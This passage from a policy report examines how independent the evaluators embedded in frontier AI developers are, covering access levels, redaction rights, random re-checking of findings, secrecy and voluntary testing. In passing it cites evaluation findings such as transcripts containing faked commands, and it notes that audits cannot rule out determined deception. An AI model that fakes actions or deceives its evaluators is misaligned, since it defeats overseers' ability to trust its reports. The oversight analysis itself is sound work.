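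| Can the evaluator see raw records? | Yes, with exceptions for outsiders' sensitive data | Not spelled out | No right to them | Unclear |
| Who can redact or veto? | The developer, for listed reasons and a limited time. No veto | Depends on confidentiality terms | The developer can redact its own documents | Unclear |
| Must anyone disclose reliance on supplied material? | Evaluators should disclose their access and terms | The developer tells the AI Office what access it gave | Only how far outsiders were involved | Unclear |

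In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier companies to accept risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Such a law would stop developers from declining to be evaluated, but it would do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers if developers could still choose and pay their evaluators.

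### Which safeguards are present?

| Safeguard | Status in AI evaluation | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assignment | Absent | Developers choose in every agreement above |
| Independent payment | Partial | METR and Transluce take no fee, but use computing from the developers they assess |
| Repeat checks by someone else | Absent as a routine | Evaluators can test a model again after its release |
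| Pay that depends on accuracy | Absent | None |
| Published due-diligence findings | Partial | Evaluators publish reports, but developers can remove evidence |

Some AI evaluators already have stronger safeguards for financial independence than the rating agencies did. But these safeguards depend on the evaluators' own policies, and the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord may well accept fees.

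Publication is only partly comparable to the American rule on loan reviews, because AI developers have no similar duty to disclose every outside review they commission. A company could commission private reviews from three evaluators and promote only the most favorable. California's rule on reporting outsiders' involvement would help a little, but readers would need to see all three reviews to tell that the company had promoted the most favorable one.

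Repeat checks matter most because they would give readers some evidence of how often evaluators such as METR and Apollo reach wrong conclusions, which nobody can say at present. Two evaluators working inside OpenAI would check each other only if they answered at least some of the same questions from the same records, without first seeing each other's answers. If one studies a training run and the other studies internal use, they are not checking each other's work.

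### Are there enough evaluators?

Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. OpenAI announced four assessors, one of which is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A random draw from such a short list could assign a biology specialist to investigate a training run.

A neutral body could begin by choosing which findings to check again, and leave the choice of evaluator for later. Suppose an evaluator's report contains 20 findings that someone else could check, and 3 of them are wrong. If the neutral body picks 4 at random and a second evaluator checks them, the chance of including at least one of the wrong ones is

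$$1-\frac{\binom{17}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}}\approx 51\%.$$

Over three such reports, the chance rises to about 88%. The first evaluator would not know which findings the body would pick, so it would have reason to be careful with all of them. The second evaluator would need far less time than a full assessment takes, but it would still need the developer to give it access.

This works for findings such as "96 transcripts contain faked commands", but less well for a judgement that risk is low. An evaluator could make more of its report checkable by listing the facts behind each judgement separately.

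Experience inside a company can also help train new evaluators. SecureBio's review of the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's February risk report was a modest start. According to 春夏冬, the group received the unredacted report and 110 more pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic may give it broader access later. Expanding access gradually is probably a more realistic way to build expertise than giving every new organisation full access at once, but it also lets the developer decide who becomes qualified.

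### Would wider access leak secrets?

An evaluator that works with several competing companies could pass one company's methods to another, even by accident. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR for this reason. It argues that such information is usually of little use for assessing risk, and says it will share some when it is highly relevant. Anthropic also keeps the METR team separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

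Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that would help define "appropriate" in the EU code. At the first level, evaluators get text-only access and minimal information about the model. At the second, they can see part of the model's workings and get substantial information. At the third, they get full access to its workings and comprehensive information. Each step up makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but also increases the harm from a leak. Charnock and colleagues believe that technical protections and safeguards from other industries could probably control much of that risk.

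Naming the levels would also make announcements easier to compare, since "deep access" could describe any of the OpenAI pilots. A reader who knew that an evaluator had the second level of access and received half the documents it asked for would have a much better idea of how far to trust a reassuring result.

Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees sensitive material and what they publish. It is a much weaker reason to let the developer choose the evaluator, since a neutral body could select from organisations that had already passed a security check. It is also not a reason to let only the company judge a disputed redaction. Transluce can at least take such disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but a government office with the right to read the unredacted text would be more independent and could also keep the details confidential.

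### Does working inside a company deepen dependence?

Six people who work for months in a developer's offices and on its laptops will come to rely on its tools and its employees' explanations. They may also form more of the personal ties that critics of METR objected to before METR's team started working there.

An evaluator that works outside the developer depends on whatever the developer sends. METR's October review shows what private records can add, and an evaluator that searches the records itself can avoid the kind of gap that affected the first Hugging Face transcripts. Embedded evaluators therefore seem likely to rely less on selected evidence but more on their relationship with the developer.

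Most of the proposed remedies address the relationship between developers and evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Anthropic wants several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. The forum's letter proposes protecting evaluators' funding. Using several evaluators is probably the most useful of these remedies, because a company would find it awkward to remove one for a harsh report when the others would notice. But if they all rely on the same search tool and it omits some records, they will all miss those records.

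In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues define levels of assurance based on how much an audit still depends on trusting the company. The lowest level comes from a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest from continuous checks. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's team at Anthropic may be closer to the second-lowest level than a six-week pilot is, but neither could rule out determined deception.

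### What if a company changes its mind?

Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. This broke no law. White's letter in December still described work with the UK's AI Security Institute as an important collaboration, so the relationship evidently continued. But the refusal shows that even a government evaluator can lose early access to a model when testing is voluntary.

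The new agreements have the same weakness. Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks, and the broader assessment planned for early 2027 is still an intention. The contract that followed Altman's pledge offered less access than he had announced. Public terms offer some protection because people can see when a company offers less than before. Critics noticed the difference in November and OpenAI had to account for it, but they could not make the company widen access.

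A law could make evaluation compulsory without fixing every detail of access in advance. For example, it could require a developer to tell a regulator whenever it ends an evaluator's access and explain why. That would take little effort and make retaliation harder to hide. Neutral assignment and a central fund would take longer to set up, because somebody would have to run them and collect the money. The signatories of the forum's letter want their conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". They also warn that embedded evaluation should add to, not replace, other outside oversight, such as access for independent researchers.
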